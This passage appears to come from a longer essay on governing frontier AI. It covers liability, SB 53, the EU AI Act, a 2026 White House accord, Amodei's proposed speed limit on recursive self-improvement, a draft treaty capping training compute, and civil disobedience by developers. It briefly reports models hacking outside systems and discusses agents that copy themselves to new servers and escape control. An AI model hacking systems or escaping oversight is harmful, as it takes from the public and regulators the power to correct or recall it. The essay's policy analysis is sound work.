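A professional norm is a standard that people in a field expect of one another. Doctors who violate theirs can lose their licence, but nobody needs a licence to build AI. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, has a code of ethics that calls for "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning, but the worst it can do to a member is expel them. Norms still affect liability, because judges deciding whether someone was negligent look at what careful people in the same field do. But following common practice isn't always enough,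 so an AI company can't excuse a missing safeguard just by showing that its rivals lacked it too. In the American case *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable anyway.

A company that makes a voluntary commitment takes on a duty to those who rely on it, such as a rival that slows down in return. But the company chooses the wording and can usually withdraw the promise. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, makes such promises somewhat firmer by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that writes a pause into its framework and then ignores it can be fined, but it may amend the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

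A law is supposed to bind even people who disagree with it, so a driver who considers a speed limit slightly too low should still keep to it. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgement. Regulators who understand a model less well than its makers may fail this test on technical questions. They can pass it more easily on coordination, because even an imperfect limit can let companies stop racing when none of them wants to be the only one to stop.

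### Slow governments and fast companies

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a framework for US regulation and argues that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" but should go through democratic processes. That principle counts against both the fifth developer's plan and OpenAI's practice of deciding for itself how fast to develop AI.

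The proposal gives the government less power than the principle suggests. Companies would have to submit the most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead without penalty. Much of what determines the pace happens earlier, when a company trains a model and uses it for research. For that stage, OpenAI proposes regular outside assessments. Policymakers would learn from these how far AI had automated its own development but would gain no power to slow it.

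OpenAI went further in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He also wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely.

The obvious objection to deferring to governments is that they are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a full day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. In four years, AI had gone from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the leading AI companies' software. A developer might conclude that waiting for governments is also a choice, and that people will die because of it.

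Governments do not lose their authority to whoever acts first, even if people may die while they deliberate. Amodei and Lehane both treat the slowness as a reason for lawmakers to hurry. Until lawmakers act, somebody has to make an interim decision, and it should leave the final choice open to them. That favors keeping a system offline for a year over releasing one that nobody can recall.

### What binds a frontier company in December 2026

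The US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. It disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) shows that the framework was still secret in September. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the government asks of companies or whether they comply.

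The government can also restrict companies without their consent. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what technology may go abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. The episode shows that officials can say no to a frontier company within days and without a new law. But Anthropic had already trained the models, and controls on who may use a model are poorly suited to stopping a company from training one in its own data centre.

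On 29 September, President Trump and six technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed that companies training frontier models should have four layers of control:

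- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal checking team is of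 little use if executives ignore it, so much depends on whether the board committee will overrule them.

California's SB 53 does have legal force. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation, but it does not approve models.

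The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the reporting duty covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model or its physical infrastructure. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which may be during training. The Commission can restrict or recall a model that is on the European market. Companies have begun to organise their safety work around such laws. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices match the Californian act and the EU's code of practice.

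Britain and China have announced plans for AI rules, but neither government has published one that would apply to training. The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants such principles to come before a British AI bill. According to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026), China's economic planning agency said in November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, which could include training.

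| Rule | Legal force | Could it stop a project before training starts? |
|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | None | No, it concerns release |
| US export controls | Binding | Not directly, though they can block release |
| White House Accord | None | Only if the company's own board acts |
| California's SB 53 | Fines | No, it requires publication and reports |
| EU AI Act | Fines and recall | No, but the Commission may learn of training early |
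| British and Chinese plans | None yet | Depends on laws not yet written |

A frontier company therefore has to tell governments a lot about its models, and governments can make it withdraw one, but it doesn't need their permission to start building.

### The same rules and a lone developer

Almost none of this applies to a lone developer who assembles an agent from rented models, as Wen did with Automaton. The accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models. The thresholds in California and Europe are based on the number of operations used to train a model, and someone who only writes code around other companies' models uses none. Retraining an open model would hardly change that. Sixteen H100s, a common type of AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, all 16 would need about 40 years to reach the European threshold and 400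 to reach California's.

The leading proposals would leave the same gap. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's plan of June 2026 would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by developers that earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Lehane wants the rules to apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to startups or small developers.

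There are good reasons for such limits. Most small developers endanger nobody, and annual audits that cost a frontier company little could ruin a startup. But the size of a training run is a poor guide to the danger from an agent that can move itself to new servers, because the agent is equally hard to recall whether its developer spent $50 or $5 billion. A better threshold for small developers would depend on what the agent can do, such as control its own money, copy itself, or change its own code while connected to the internet.

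Without such a rule, mostly general law applies. Computer-crime statutes, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punish people who break into other people's systems. They usually require intent or knowledge, which prosecutors may struggle to prove against a developer who sincerely expected that the agent would not break into any. Victims can sue for negligence, but only after the harm, and a lone developer may have little money to pay them. A court can sometimes forbid an act in advance, but the other four developers would have to persuade a judge that serious harm was likely, while the fifth held most of the evidence about the system.

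In practice, the companies that supply the model and the servers can refuse more quickly, because they can close an account without proving anything to a judge. This leaves private companies to decide what smaller developers may build, which is uncomfortable when those developers compete with them. Closing accounts also doesn't stop someone who runs an open model on their own machines.

### Amodei's five principles

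Amodei's November essay proposes that US legislation include at least five elements. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development more generally. Risk assessments, audits and evaluators would mainly show what a company was doing, while a speed limit would restrict what it could do next.

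The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 14-day wait could grow. Häggström supposes that AI might need six more generations of models to become critically dangerous once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, whereas six of the 60-to-90-day waits that Amodei wants in law would total 12 to 18 months. By that reckoning, Anthropic's experiment with 14-day waits gives little protection, but the proposed law might provide at least the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks safety work needs.

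Anthropic's June framework would let the government block or delay the release of a model that posed a catastrophic risk. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), it would require tests for risks from automated AI research as well as from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. OpenAI also supports compulsory testing, but its blueprint would let the developer decide what to do about a bad result.

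They also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state laws on the same frontier risks. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepted a "surgical" version, which would let states regulate matters outside the federal law's safety functions. By November, in a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. He also argued that people should be able to sue a company that fails to take reasonable care, even if it obeys the new law. This is sensible, because a rule written for this year's models may miss an obvious danger in next year's.

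Congress has enacted none of this. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that US legislation has largely stalled but could move when the Democrats take control of both houses in January. Even then, the White House may be unreceptive.

### A treaty that could stop a project before it starts

The most detailed proposal for an outright prohibition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty led by the United States and China that could last for decades. They want it to cover the whole world because they think a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months if the United States paused alone, and somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both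 countries paused.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty's strict limits would forbid anyone to train its equal by the same method. People could keep using existing models.

Inspectors would enforce the limits mainly by tracking chips. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed earlier, someone with a cluster of that size could secretly pass 10²² operations, the threshold for needing approval, in about two weeks. Reaching 10²⁴, where the ban begins,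 would take four years, so training a banned model in secret would be very hard.

Better algorithms would weaken that protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, which the same 16 chips could perform in 18 days. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Countries that broke the treaty would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and if those failed, action to disrupt their projects.

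The draft treaty would let governments refuse permission before training begins, a power they lack under present law. It is less suited to lone developers. Wen could probably still have released Automaton, because the treaty allows people to run existing models and its chip rules would not cover code written around those models.

The draft may also be out of date. Scher and colleagues warn that if companies have already built AI that can substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, so a treaty signed now would probably need those more invasive controls.

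### Feasibility, incumbents and state power

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents the "rejection of global governance" as American policy, and Brookings (2026) describes a widening divide between the United States and China at this summer's AI summits. But Amodei notes that the White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and OpenAI wants an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when needed.

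A hotline is a much smaller step than letting foreign inspectors into data centres, but governments can build an agreement in stages, as Scher and colleagues propose, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The absence of a treaty is a good reason not to rely on one in 2027, but a poor reason to oppose the early stages, which would be useful even if the full treaty never came.

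Another objection is that rules protect the companies already ahead. Lehane says a federal law should not entrench them, and size thresholds help by sparing small companies the cost. The treaty is harder to defend on this point. If nobody could train a model using more than 10²⁴ operations but companies could keep selling their existing models, today's leaders would keep their customers and face no new rival of equal strength. Governments could limit this advantage by regulating prices or making the leaders license their models to others. Without such measures, a company's support for a freeze is weaker evidence that it fears the technology.

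One objection to the treaty's inspections and research restrictions is that they are state overreach. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence built on the present course might leave 1 to 10 people in control of the most powerful technology ever made, which would threaten freedom more. They add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict some nuclear research, and that narrow powers and shared control between countries would reduce abuse. This reply is strong against someone who would rather leave superintelligence to private companies, but weaker against someone who wants no superintelligence and also distrusts the inspectors.

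The events of June raise a more immediate concern. Officials who can withdraw a model under unpublished criteria could use that power to punish a critic. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", so outsiders have particular reason to want to see the evidence when the government acts against his company. A power to refuse is easier to accept if officials must publish the standard, give written reasons by a deadline and defend them in court. The developer would then know what to change, and the public could tell whether safety or politics motivated the decision.

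### Letting outsiders in

A developer can also change the rules by acting first. In mid-September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for a law or for its rivals. About two weeks later, the White House Accord called for outside auditors or evaluators at all the signatories' frontier projects. In November, Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement. The summer's break-ins would have put pressure on the White House anyway, so Anthropic's example may not have caused the accord. But a company will find it harder to tell Congress that outside scrutiny is impossible when a competitor already allows it.

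The accord's outside check is weaker than Anthropic's. An auditor who visits once a year, as in OpenAI's blueprint, depends heavily on what the company has prepared. An evaluator with an employee's access can read internal discussions, question staff and watch a training run while there is still time to change it. Neither can forbid anything, so their influence comes from telling a board, a regulator or the public what executives might prefer not to disclose.

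This works only if the company cannot remove evaluators for an unwelcome report. Under a voluntary arrangement, it can end their access. Evaluators who spend months inside a company may also come to share its assumptions. A law could fix both problems by having a public body choose the evaluators, rotate them between companies and guarantee their access.

A company that admits evaluators also acts unilaterally, but it needs nobody else's permission. The decision puts few risks on strangers, and the company can reverse it if it works badly. So the usual complaint about unilateral development is that other people have to live with the result, not that the developer acts first.

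Defying a request also sets a precedent that may mislead others. If the fifth developer's system has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, its launch will very likely end well, and the next developer will then cite the success as proof that the worriers were wrong.

### Breaking a bad rule

Lawmakers may pass a bad rule, and people are sometimes right to break laws for moral reasons. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change a law or policy. Ignoring a request breaks no law, so the fifth developer can't justify ignoring the other four as civil disobedience. But the usual tests for civil disobedience can help judge a developer who defies a regulator.

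Openness is one condition for justifiably breaking a law. Martin Luther King Jr. wrote in *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963) that a person who breaks an unjust law must do it "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty". A company that secretly trains a model above a legal limit fails this test, even if the limit is foolish. Secrecy also denies other people the chance to object or protect themselves.

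Disobedience should normally be a last resort as well. Losing a vote is not enough to justify it, since nearly every law has opponents. Rawls thought people should disobey only after the majority had refused their sincere appeals, though he allowed exceptions in extreme cases. A frontier company has lawyers, lobbyists and easy access to ministers, so it has many more appeals to try first than a lone researcher does.

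The harm must also be limited and reversible. Someone who sits in a forbidden seat can be wrong about the law without doing lasting harm. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, warns that people joined the Manhattan Project because of plausible arguments that it would prevent a greater horror. He recommends principles that work even "in worlds in which you are wrong", including ones that limit the damage.

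Some defiance of AI rules could pass these tests. Under the draft treaty, a hospital researcher might need 20 chips, four more than the limit, for a program that reads X-rays. The researcher could apply for an exemption, lose an appeal, then run the program at a published address and invite inspectors to watch. If the authorities turned out to be right, they could switch it off. A company might also publicly refuse an order to remove a safeguard from its model and challenge the order in court, keeping the safeguard in place while a judge decides.

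A developer who breaks a ban by connecting a self-improving system to the internet could be just as open and sincere as someone who commits civil disobedience, and could have tried every appeal. But civil disobedience is meant to persuade the majority, who can then change the law or keep it. If the system escaped control, the majority would lose that choice, and the developer could not bring the system back by accepting a prison sentence.
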